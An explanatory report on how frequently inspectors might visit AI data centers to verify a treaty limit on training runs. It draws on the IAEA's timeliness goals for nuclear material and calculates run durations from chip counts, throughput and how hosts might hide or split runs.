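# How often to inspect AI data centers: scheduled visits, random visits and resident inspectors

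## What the inspections would check and how visits can be timed

Data center inspection is a proposed way to check whether states are keeping to an agreement that limits the training of artificial intelligence (AI) models. The inspectorate, either an international body or a rival state, would send inspectors to the buildings where models are trained to look for training runs that the agreement forbids. The state or company whose building they enter is the host. How long a forbidden run could continue before outsiders discovered it depends largely on how often inspectors visit and how much warning the host gets.

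Arms control negotiators have disagreed over such details before. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive nuclear test ban in early 1963 differed only in the yearly quota of on-site inspections. The two governments never agreed on a quota, and the treaty they signed that August left underground tests legal.

### What a large training run is

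The AI models behind today's chatbots are very long lists of numbers, called parameters, that turn a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. Training sets those numbers. The chips take in a batch of text, compute the model's prediction, measure the error, work out how much each parameter contributed to it and adjust the parameters slightly. They repeat this for many thousands of batches. Pretraining, in which the model learns its basic capabilities from a large dataset, is the longest and most expensive stage (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). Later stages refine the model's behaviour and can also take a great deal of computing, so whoever drafts a limit has to say whether they count towards it.

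The usual measure of a run's size is its total FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, for instance a single multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts the total at

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments in the training text. Two of the six operations go into making the prediction, and the other four into tracing the error back and computing the corrections. For a model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text, the rule gives 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Models that use only some of their parameters for each token need less.

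An agreement might cap or ban runs by this figure for two reasons. Models trained with more FLOP have tended to be more capable, so the total is a rough indicator of how dangerous the result could be. Outsiders can also calculate the most a site could have computed, without examining the model, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed and the time available. A prohibited run is then a run above the FLOP limit that the host has not declared or has no approval for.

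A fixed FLOP limit becomes looser over time, because better training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026, proposes thresholds based on capability instead, measured mainly by perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a lower score means a better model. Capability is closer to what people worry about, but it is harder for inspectors to check because they need a finished model and permission to run tests on it. A rival state is more likely to let foreigners count its chips than query its most advanced system. A FLOP limit is therefore a more practical basis for inspections, though a cruder guide to risk.

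### What inspectors would find in the building

AI data centers supply the computing power to train and run AI models. They contain racks of servers with specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar designs. Fast network links connect the chips so that thousands of them can work on one model at the same time. Storage systems hold the training data and saved copies of models. Software called a scheduler assigns jobs to the chips and usually keeps a log of those jobs. Much of the rest of the site is electrical and cooling equipment.

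Inspectors would have to check that the chips the host reported are present and that none have gone to another building. They would also have to find out what the chips have been computing, because the same chips can train a new model one week and answer customers' questions the next, and the two uses look much the same from the aisle between the racks. If a developer spreads one training run over several sites, each site's share may fall below the limit while the total exceeds it. The inspectorate would have to compare its findings across sites to rule that out.

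Inspectors can only visit data centers they know about. A declared data center is one whose location and AI chips the host state has reported under the agreement. A state could also build a secret one, and finding it would depend on satellite imagery, chip sales records, informants and intelligence services. Well-timed visits to declared sites still help indirectly, because a state that cannot cheat safely there has to acquire chips that nobody has counted, and then power and cool them without being noticed.

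### Evidence that lasts and evidence that passes

Some signs of a training run exist only while it is under way. These include the programs loaded on the chips, the pattern of traffic on the network between them, and the partly trained parameters in their memory. An inspector in the building with the right access can observe these directly. The signs disappear once the run has ended and the operator has given the chips another job.

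Other signs of a run remain after it has ended, and these records or traces are called lasting evidence. The scheduler's log shows which job ran on which chips and for how long. Developers save copies of the model, known as checkpoints, at intervals during training so that they don't lose weeks of work to a hardware fault. The electricity supplier has meter readings, and the staff remember what they did.

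Such evidence may not last, because the host holds most of it. An operator can delete a log or write a false one. The finished model is easy to carry away, since one trillion parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fit on a drive the size of a paperback. Electricity records are harder to falsify where a separate company keeps them, but they show only that the chips were working hard, as they would be during an approved run or a busy month of customer traffic. Inspectors who rely on lasting evidence need some reason to believe that the host could not have removed it.

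One remedy is unattended monitoring, which uses sealed instruments and cameras to record short-lived evidence continuously, without an inspector present. For example, a sealed device on the network links could store a summary of the traffic for inspectors to read weeks later. This works only if the host cannot tamper with the device or route traffic around it.

Suppose inspectors come every 90 days, and the host starts a 60-day run the morning after they leave. Their next visit comes about a month after the run ends, so they discover it only if it left lasting evidence. If it didn't, the host can do the same again after they leave. Visiting every 45 days would put inspectors in the building during the run, when even temporary evidence would be enough to reveal it, unless the host suspended the job for the day of the visit.

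Late discovery is a problem even when the records are perfect. An inspectorate that finds a training run halfway through can still demand that the host stop it, but once the run is finished, the model exists and copies of it may be anywhere. An agreement therefore needs a timeliness goal, the longest time the inspectorate accepts between a violation and its detection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, has long used such goals for nuclear material. A timeliness goal is paired with a detection probability, the chance that inspectors find a violation within that time.

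### Three ways to time the visits

A scheduled inspection takes place on a date that the host knows well in advance. The host can have the right staff and documents ready, which makes access orderly and inexpensive. But advance notice also lets the host fit a run between two visits or remove evidence before one.

For a random inspection, the inspectorate picks the date at random and doesn't tell the host until it gives notice. The host then can't count on any week being safe for a prohibited run, so a modest number of visits can deter cheating at many sites. However, random inspections offer only a chance of detection, and both sides have to be ready at any time. Much depends on the notice period, the time between telling the host which site the inspectors will visit and letting them in, because a host can do more with several days' warning than with a few hours. Treaties also tend to set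 an inspection quota, the maximum number of inspections in a year. The Americans and Soviets deadlocked over this number in 1963.

Resident inspectors stay at the site all year. This leaves the smallest gaps in observation, but it costs the most in salaries and exposes the host to the greatest risk of spying. In portal monitoring, a less intrusive version, inspectors permanently check what passes through the gates but don't enter the site, as American teams did outside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk. At a data center, this would detect a truckload of chips but not a training run, because the trained model can leave by cable.

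An agreement can combine scheduled visits, random visits and resident inspectors. Published proposals for AI agreements include both visits and permanent monitoring, and it may make sense to station a resident team at a large site but visit a small one only occasionally.

### Where things stood in December 2026

Martin and Kelly (2026) say in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that frontier AI development can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. But as of December 2026, no publicly known treaty provided for inspections of AI data centers.

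The most important step between states was a dialogue between the United States and China. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced the dialogue in late September and that the two sides were due to meet by November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two governments' statements. Washington now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and Beijing does not, but both governments agree to exchange views on risks and benefits and to have a communication channel for incidents. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, added that he expected the two sides to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*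 (2026). Sharing methods does not commit either country to letting the other verify anything.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington moved to further restrict China's access to AI technology. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Bessent on one substantive point, an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Outsiders would find it very hard to check compliance with this principle. The chip dispute probably also makes inspections harder to negotiate, since foreign inspectors in a Chinese data center would learn exactly which chips China has managed to obtain.

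In the United States, the main instrument was a voluntary accord that President Trump and the heads of large technology companies reached at the White House on 29 September. According to the Cyprus Mail, the companies agreed to keep their tools from breaking into other systems and to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines that followed on 3 December: an external auditor for each company by 31 December 2026 and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The signatories are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The auditors would be the companies' own contractors. The reported terms don't limit the size of training runs or give any foreign government a right of entry.

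The heads of two leading laboratories wanted to go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, calls for legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve their own successors. He also calls for evaluators inside the companies with access similar to that of employees, and says Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators are the closest the industry has to resident inspectors, though they work with the company's consent and not under a treaty. Amodei considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, so his position supports slowing development but not a general ban on training.

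Both companies had also held back their own work. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. OpenAI complains in its statement that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards. The same ignorance is more serious between governments. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, an introduction for lay readers, josefely (2026) argues that a slowdown by one country alone does not work, and discusses how each could check on the other. Public opinion would not obviously stand in the way, at least in America. In a poll from early October that josefely cites, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing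 too fast.

Under Anthropic's other new measure, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable successors. An outside inspector would have to visit within those two weeks to confirm this by direct observation. Anyone who came later would depend on the company's logs.

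## Setting a deadline for detection: the IAEA's timeliness goals

Nuclear inspectors have worked to deadlines since the 1970s. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards, of their nuclear material. The objective of these inspections, under the 1972 model agreement, is the timely detection of any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, and the deterrence of diversion through the risk of early detection. Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use to make weapons or for purposes unknown. The agreement doesn't specify how much material is significant or how quickly inspectors must detect a diversion for detection to be timely.

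The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of technical experts, supplied the missing numbers. The panel worked on the problem for several years and submitted its estimates in 1977, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005). The panel described the estimates as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements, and the IAEA accepted them on those terms.

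The IAEA later turned the guidelines into routine rules. According to Bytchkov and Carlson's *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, the wording of the model agreement was too imprecise for inspectors to apply. The IAEA therefore restated the objective as a concrete task: to detect in time the diversion of one significant quantity from a facility. This task became the basis of the Safeguards Criteria, which told inspectors what to check at each type of facility and how often. Larrimore, technical secretary of the project to write the Criteria, recalls in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective* that the IAEA began it in 1987 to make its inspections more consistent around the world. The Criteria took effect in 1991.

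### From one bomb's worth of material to a visiting rhythm

The calculation starts with the amount of nuclear material a state would need for a bomb, which inspections are meant to keep it from acquiring. The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the manufacture of a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20% of the uranium is the isotope uranium-235, it is enough to contain 25 kg of that isotope. For low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel of power reactors, it is enough to contain 75 kg of uranium-235, and the material must be enriched further before it can be used in a bomb. These figures allow for material lost during processing, so they differ from critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

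Conversion time is the time a state needs to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb, and it depends on the form of the material. Plutonium metal only needs casting and machining, while plutonium oxide, a powder, has to go through a chemical step first. Spent reactor fuel is intensely radioactive, and the state has to separate the plutonium from it in a reprocessing plant. Low-enriched uranium takes longest because the state has to enrich it further.

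In the 2001 edition of the glossary, the IAEA defines detection time as the longest period that may pass between a diversion and its discovery, and says it should correspond roughly to the conversion time. In practice, the agency uses three timeliness goals: one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that are free of the radioactive products of reactor use, three months for the same materials inside irradiated fuel, and one year for material that needs further enrichment or irradiation before it can be used in a bomb.

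| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxide or another unirradiated compound or mixture | as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

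Finally, the IAEA turns these goals into visits. About once a year, the operator of a facility measures and lists all the nuclear material it holds, and inspectors verify the list. This check is meant to reveal a slow diversion, in which the host takes a little at a time. Inspectors also make interim visits between the yearly checks to look for an abrupt diversion, in which a whole significant quantity disappears at once. If the IAEA relied on visits alone, the yearly check could meet the one-year goal for a plant with only low-enriched uranium. A plant with spent fuel would also need three interim visits a year, and one with separated plutonium would need eleven.

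The agreements also limit how often inspectors can come. Routine inspections must be kept to the minimum that still makes safeguards effective, and a site that holds and handles no more than 5 kg of plutonium a year gets at most one annually.

### The assumption that everything else is ready

The conversion times are short because they leave out most of the work of building a bomb. The IAEA assumes that the state already has all the plants it needs, has rehearsed the process with parts made of a substitute material, and has built and tested every non-nuclear component. The estimates cover only the period from the material's arrival at the conversion workshop to the completion of the metal parts, so they exclude transporting the material and assembling the weapon.

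The assumption is this pessimistic because inspectors can weigh plutonium in a declared store, but a workshop that has practised only on substitute metals contains no nuclear material for them to account for. If the deadline allowed time for work that the state had already done in secret, it would be too late. The Safeguards Criteria applied this assumption everywhere, so a country with no known interest in weapons had the same inspection timetable as one under suspicion if both held the same material in the same kind of facility.

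Larrimore reports that members with large nuclear programs felt over-inspected and pressed the IAEA to become more efficient. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program in 1991 exposed a different weakness, since timely checks of declared material had not revealed Iraq's undeclared plants. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary supplement under which states provide more information and open more locations to inspectors.

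The protocol also made longer deadlines possible. When a state has it in force and the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activities, the agency can conclude that all the nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. It first drew this conclusion about a state in 1999. This conclusion weakens the assumption behind the short conversion times, which is that a hidden plant is ready for the plutonium. Without one, the state would have to build a plant after the diversion, or at least risk discovery while building it beforehand. The IAEA therefore accepts longer detection times in these states. It can also reduce inspections at some of their facilities, an arrangement called integrated safeguards.

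The state-level approach extends this reasoning by fitting the inspection plan to each country. The IAEA began developing such plans in the early 2000s and has tailored them more closely to individual countries since 2011. Its analysts first identify the technically plausible routes by which a state could obtain a significant quantity of weapons material in metal form. For example, a state might divert spent fuel, reprocess it secretly at a declared plant and turn the plutonium into metal at a hidden site. The analysts then set a target for detecting particular steps, such as a required probability of discovering the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. They choose how often and how thoroughly to inspect in order to meet that target.

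Six factors shape the plan, including the country's nuclear industry, the quality of its own accounting and its record of cooperation with inspectors. The 2022 glossary accordingly redefines detection time as an estimate of the time available to detect a step, such as the time from diversion to the end of the route. A country that would need a long time to turn its spent fuel into a bomb can have fewer visits than one with a reprocessing plant nearby, and inspectors can spend the time they save on the steps that matter more.

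This is a sensible way to use a limited staff, but outsiders find it harder to check than a fixed timetable. The Washington think tank FDD (2017) points out that integrated safeguards still include minimum goals for quantity and timeliness, but that the IAEA's annual implementation report no longer shows whether inspectors met them. A government worried about its neighbour's plutonium would presumably want that information. In an AI agreement between rivals, a published inspection interval that both sides can count on might be worth some wasted visits, at least until the inspectorate had good evidence about undeclared data centers.

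### A worked example: a plutonium store

Suppose a store holds 400 kg of separated plutonium as oxide powder, in 200 cans of 2 kg each. That is 50 significant quantities, and any four cans hold one significant quantity. The conversion time for oxide is one to three weeks, and the timeliness goal is one month. If inspectors verify the full inventory in January, they have to make an interim visit every month from February to December, for a total of twelve visits.

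At an interim visit, the inspectors compare the records with the previous month's, count the cans, check the seals and review the camera footage. Counting alone isn't enough, because the host could have replaced stolen cans with dummies. The inspectors therefore also measure a random sample. If the host has swapped four of the 200 cans and the inspectors measure n of them, the probability that at least one dummy is in the sample is

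P = 1 − [(200 − n)(199 − n)(198 − n)(197 − n)] / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197),

provided that a measurement always exposes a dummy. In the 2001 glossary, the IAEA gives the detection probabilities it uses for planning such samples as 90% for a high level and 20% for a low one. By this formula, the inspectors would have to measure 87 cans for a 90% chance but only 11 for a 20% chance. A timeliness goal by itself therefore doesn't say how good an inspection is. Twelve visits a year at the low level are much less demanding than twelve at the high one, even though both follow a monthly timetable.

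Inspection effort at the store is also limited, to 50 person-days a year if it counts as a sealed store. Spread evenly over twelve visits, that is about four person-days each, or two inspectors for two days. Measuring 87 cans in that time might be difficult, which is one reason inspectors rely on seals and cameras to show that nobody has touched the cans since the last visit. For plants that handle large amounts of plutonium, the agreements allow much more effort and, in practice, continuous inspection, as at Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant.

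Suppose the host removes four cans just after the February visit. The inspectors return about 30 days later and discover the loss, which meets the goal. If the host had a workshop ready nearby, however, it finished the metal parts between nine and 23 days before the inspectors returned. The IAEA can make the timing less convenient for the host by choosing some inspection dates at random, but the monthly goal still allows inspectors to discover the loss after the parts are finished.

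### Are the goals too long?

Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, centres his criticism on this gap. He accepts the estimate of 7–10 days for metal and checks it against the production of the Hiroshima bomb. He estimates that the United States had probably not produced enough highly enriched uranium for the weapon before 14 July 1945, and the last uranium parts left New Mexico by air on 26 July. After allowing two days to bring the metal from Tennessee, he concludes that Los Alamos made the last parts in nine days or less. A modern state could presumably work as fast, so he finds it puzzling that the IAEA allows a month, at least three times as long. For oxides, he considers even the upper estimate of three weeks too generous, because a small, well-shielded laboratory could turn several bombs' worth of oxide into metal in a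 few days.

He also thinks the significant quantities are too large, by a factor of about eight for plutonium and highly enriched uranium. He cites his own organisation's estimates that a technically advanced state could make a 10-kiloton bomb with 2 kg of plutonium. In the example above, that is one can, and the inspectors would have to measure 180 of the 200 cans to have a 90% chance of including it. A smaller threshold might also shorten the conversion time, because there would be less material to process.

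The longer goals are also hard to meet, because measurements at a reprocessing plant are never exact. Cochran puts the usual discrepancy in the accounts at 0.5% to 1% of the material processed. A pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year, about 1% of it plutonium, processes roughly 800 kg of plutonium, so the discrepancy is 4–8 kg, up to a full significant quantity. Some commercial plants are ten times larger. Cochran estimates that a state could take a significant quantity from a large plant in about a month without detection, unless someone informed on it. More frequent visits would not necessarily solve this, since inspectors who return every week with the same instruments still can't distinguish a small theft from a measurement error.

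How quickly a state could turn low-enriched uranium into bomb material depends on whether it has a hidden enrichment plant. If it does, Cochran thinks conversion could take weeks to months, while the timeliness goal is one year. He calculates that starting from reactor fuel instead of natural uranium can cut the enrichment work for one bomb's worth by more than 80%, if the state is willing to waste some of the uranium. Larrimore, who helped write the Safeguards Criteria, also wanted to revise this goal and in 2009 suggested a change for states outside integrated safeguards.

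Cochran's most important objection concerns what happens after detection. Inspectors have to confirm what they have found, the IAEA's staff have to report to its Board of Governors, and the board has to report to the United Nations Security Council. Governments then need time to apply pressure. For detection to prevent a bomb, the timetable has to satisfy

time between visits + time to confirm + time to respond < conversion time.

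Plutonium metal has a conversion time of 7–10 days. The gap between monthly visits is already longer than that, and even daily visits would leave little more than a week for diplomacy. Cochran doesn't think any inspection schedule can solve this. He would set each timeliness goal at the lower end of the conversion time. Because that time can be too short to police, he would also prohibit states without nuclear weapons from holding a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and from running enrichment plants or sizeable reprocessing plants.

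The case for the existing goals rests on deterrence. The IAEA expects the risk of early detection to discourage states from diverting material, and expects this effect to grow with its ability to detect violations. It doesn't claim to give absolute assurance, and it considers the strength of the effect essentially impossible to quantify. On this view, detection can sometimes come after the bomb is finished, as long as it is likely enough and soon enough that a government expects exposure and its consequences to outweigh whatever it would gain. A state that diverted plutonium from the store would have at most a few weeks with its new weapon before the world found out, and it could then face sanctions or a military attack. The conversion times are also for a state that has prepared perfectly, and most states would take longer.

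This is a reasonable defence of inspecting monthly instead of weekly, but it defends something weaker than "timely detection" suggests. Deterrence works on governments that fear exposure, and a government that has decided to build a bomb whatever the consequences may not care if inspectors discover it three weeks later. Larrimore himself describes the main goal of safeguards as early warning that gives governments time to act. For separated plutonium, a one-month goal cannot provide that warning if the host is as well prepared as the IAEA assumes. He also concedes that the Safeguards Criteria suited states that wanted to keep their obligations and were not enough for cases like Iraq, North Korea and Iran.

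### Applying the method to another field

An inspectorate using this method has to define the harmful endpoint precisely. The IAEA chose finished metal parts, a point shortly before a usable weapon. For a limit on AI training, the obvious choice is the completed model, since nobody can retrieve all its copies. The FLOP limit would then replace the significant quantity. An earlier endpoint, such as a half-trained model that is already dangerous, would require a shorter deadline.

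The inspectorate then has to work out how long a well-prepared host needs to reach the endpoint. Like the IAEA, it should assume the host has already done everything it could do unobserved. For a data center, this means that the training data are ready, the engineers have tested the software on small runs and the chips are connected. The host then needs only the time the run itself takes, which depends on the size of the limit and the number of chips. The inspectorate has to subtract from this the time it needs to confirm a finding and the time governments need to stop the run.

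Nuclear inspectors get a second chance to detect a violation that data center inspectors may not get. If inspectors overlook four cans missing from a store at one monthly check, they can still find the loss at the next. After a prohibited run, all the chips are still in their racks, so a later visit can reveal the run only if lasting evidence remains.

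## How long a prohibited training run takes

Data center inspectors would need their own version of the conversion time, and most of it is arithmetic. Four numbers determine how long a training run lasts:

duration = total FLOP / (number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × share of peak achieved)

The peak is the highest speed the manufacturer publishes for a chip. Chips fall short of it in training because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and because some fail and hold up the rest. The share of peak achieved accounts for these losses.

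The H100, an NVIDIA chip from 2022, is a convenient unit because its peak is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40% of peak, one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. A cluster of 10,000 chips takes 29 days to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and a cluster of 100,000 takes 2.9 days. Draft treaties set different limits, so the table gives the duration for three sizes of run.

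| Chips | Peak per chip (FLOP per second) | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100-class | 10¹⁵ | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 H100-class | 10¹⁵ | 2.9 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 H100-class | 10¹⁵ | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 Rubin | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.7 hours | 17 hours | 7.2 days |

The last row is for Rubin, NVIDIA's current data center chip, with the peak that NVIDIA publishes for it and the same 40% share.

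### Choosing the right peak and share

Manufacturers publish several peak speeds for the same chip. For a rack of 72 GB300 chips, the generation before Rubin, NVIDIA lists a speed that works out to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip. This appears to be the speed for sparse calculations, in which the chip skips some numbers because they are zero. NVIDIA's more detailed description of the chip gives separate 8-bit peaks for sparse and dense calculations. The dense peak, which applies to ordinary training, is half the sparse one, so the relevant peak for the GB300 is probably about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. An inspectorate that used the sparse figure would calculate half the true duration of a training run.

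A recent measurement supports the 40% share. According to *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026), a report in the Russian technology press, NVIDIA trained one of its own models on 12,288 GB300 chips at 1.06 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip. That is 42% of the dense peak if NVIDIA used 16-bit numbers, which the report doesn't specify. At this speed, the cluster would take 89 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. NVIDIA also found that tripling the cluster from 4,096 chips reduced efficiency by less than 2%, so the duration falls almost in proportion to the number of chips, at least at this scale.

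The share can rise without new equipment. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, which covers the latest round of an industry speed test, reports that better software made the same NVIDIA hardware 20–85% faster, depending on the model being trained.

The number format matters even more. Chips calculate faster but less accurately when they store each number in fewer bits. The table is based on 16-bit training, but NVIDIA's 8-bit training peak for Rubin is 1.75 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. At 40% of that peak, 100,000 Rubin chips would complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 40 hours instead of a week. The cloud company CoreWeave calculates that Rubin chips trained a test model 2.7 times as fast as the same number of GB200s, an older chip. Rubin's 16-bit peak is only about 1.6 times as high as the GB200's, so the time in the last row of the table is probably too long. A cautious inspectorate would assume the fastest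 format in which the host could plausibly train.

### Reported runs and today's data centers

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI computing, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 95 days using 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B for 89 days using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took 90 days and 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By the formula, Grok 3 would have needed about 110,000 H100-class chips. This fits the size of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which, according to Epoch AI, grew from the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 to 200,000 in February 2025.

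Grok 3 took 17 times as much computing to train as GPT-4, but the training run lasted about as long. The developers seem to have used additional chips to train larger models, not to finish sooner. An inspectorate that based its timeliness goal on these 90 days would give a cheating host far too much time, because a host that wants only to exceed a fixed limit has no reason to take three months.

Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 GPT-4-scale training runs each month. If the whole site worked on one run at a time, each would take about 31 hours. Lee expects another Microsoft site, in Wisconsin, to be able to complete more than 225 a month by the end of 2027, or about one every three hours.

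OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had the computing power of 764,000 H100s in late October 2026, according to Epoch AI (2026). At 40% of peak, it could complete 10²⁵ FLOP in nine hours and 10²⁶ in 3.8 days. The largest run Epoch AI lists, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Abilene could match in 19 days.

Much smaller sites would still finish a training run quickly. NVIDIA calculates that a 100-megawatt data center can hold 40,000 Rubin chips, which would take about 18 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, has ten times that power.

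Very small sites matter less, because a prohibited run there could take too long to be worth starting. A developer that waited for better chips and methods could start later and still finish first. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, although the cutoff could plausibly be anywhere from six to 14 months. Completing 10²⁶ FLOP in nine months takes roughly 11,000 H100-class chips or 2,700 Rubin chips (38 racks of them). Inspectors could visit a lone site with fewer chips less often if the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, but not if it were 10²⁴.

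### Hiding a run in ordinary work

The calculations for Abilene are for a prohibited run that uses the entire site, which would interrupt all its other work. A host that wanted to avoid attention might use only a tenth of the chips while the others continued to serve customers. The run would then take 38 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 3.8.

A large AI company also has plenty of legitimate work that could hide a prohibited training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, including rented chips, and reports that the company divided its computing that year about equally between serving customers and research and development. Most of its research computing in 2024 went to experiments, not to the final training of models, so an outsider could mistake a prohibited run for another series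 of experiments.

The host could also split the run among several data centers. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* names Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 as models trained across more than one cluster. Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus* describes how Meta links hundreds of thousands of chips in separate buildings into one system and has already used that system for training. Four sites with 25,000 H100-class chips each could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days, as quickly as one site with 100,000, if the connections between them were fast enough. If slow connections cut the chips' output from 40% to 30% of their peak, the run would take 39 days.

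Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect a state that breaks a training ban to split the run among separate groups of chips. They warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centers. The inspectorate should therefore calculate the duration of a run from all the chips that a host could plausibly connect, not only those at the site it is about to visit.

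Pausing makes a run longer but harder to observe. The host can save the state of the training, give the chips ordinary work while inspectors are in the building, and resume after they leave. It could divide a 29-day run into six stretches of about five days. The saved state is several times larger than the finished model because it includes data needed to continue training, but for a model with one trillion parameters it would take up only about 14 terabytes. The host loses little except the days it pauses.

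Because a training run can be paused, inspectors can't rely on the length of any single job. They have to add up the work that the chips could have done since the last reliable check. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips have done and shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours. Abilene supplies the equivalent of 18 million a day, so even a few percent of unexplained time would add up to a prohibited run within months.

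### Training after pretraining

Reinforcement learning is one of the stages after pretraining. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make successful answers more likely. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which is the same operation as answering customers' questions, so this stage is particularly difficult to recognise from outside.

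Generating the attempts takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with one trillion parameters that writes ten trillion tokens uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP before any adjustment to its parameters. If the limit covers only the adjustments, a host can do most of this work legally.

The host can also reach a dangerous model sooner by starting with one that the agreement permits and training it further, which takes days or weeks of reinforcement learning and no new pretraining. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on pretraining but recognise that international agreements may eventually have to focus on later training or on the use of finished models. An agreement could partly address this by counting the FLOP of every training stage towards the original model's total, though inspectors would then need a reliable history of each model.

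### Better algorithms

Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the FLOP needed to train an equally capable model by a factor of three each year, with a plausible range of two to six. Suppose training a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, or 29 days on 100,000 H100-class chips. A year later, training an equally capable model on the same chips would take about ten days, with a range of five to 14. After two years, the central estimate would be just over three days.

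Algorithmic progress makes a model trained with a fixed amount of FLOP more capable, but it doesn't change how quickly a host can reach a fixed FLOP limit. Drafters can respond by regularly lowering the limit, but each reduction also shortens the run that inspectors have to catch.

Growth in computing power also shortens training runs. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Together with a threefold annual gain from algorithms, this would cut the time to train a given model at the largest site by a factor of ten each year. An agreement might stop the growth in hardware by freezing the number of chips. Better algorithms are harder to prevent because researchers can share them on paper. A training ban would probably still slow their progress by restricting the large experiments that test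 them. An inspection interval that is adequate when the agreement takes effect may be much too long two years later, so the agreement needs a procedure for shortening it without a new treaty.

### The finished model as an endpoint

The AI counterpart of conversion time is the time a well-prepared host needs to get from the start of a prohibited run to the completed model. At Abilene, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take under four days, less than the 7–10 days for plutonium metal. On 10,000 H100-class chips, the same run would take more than nine months, comparable to the conversion time for low-enriched uranium.

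The host could do much of the preparation legally. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, considers experiments essential before a long and costly pretraining run. The host could keep each experiment below the limit.

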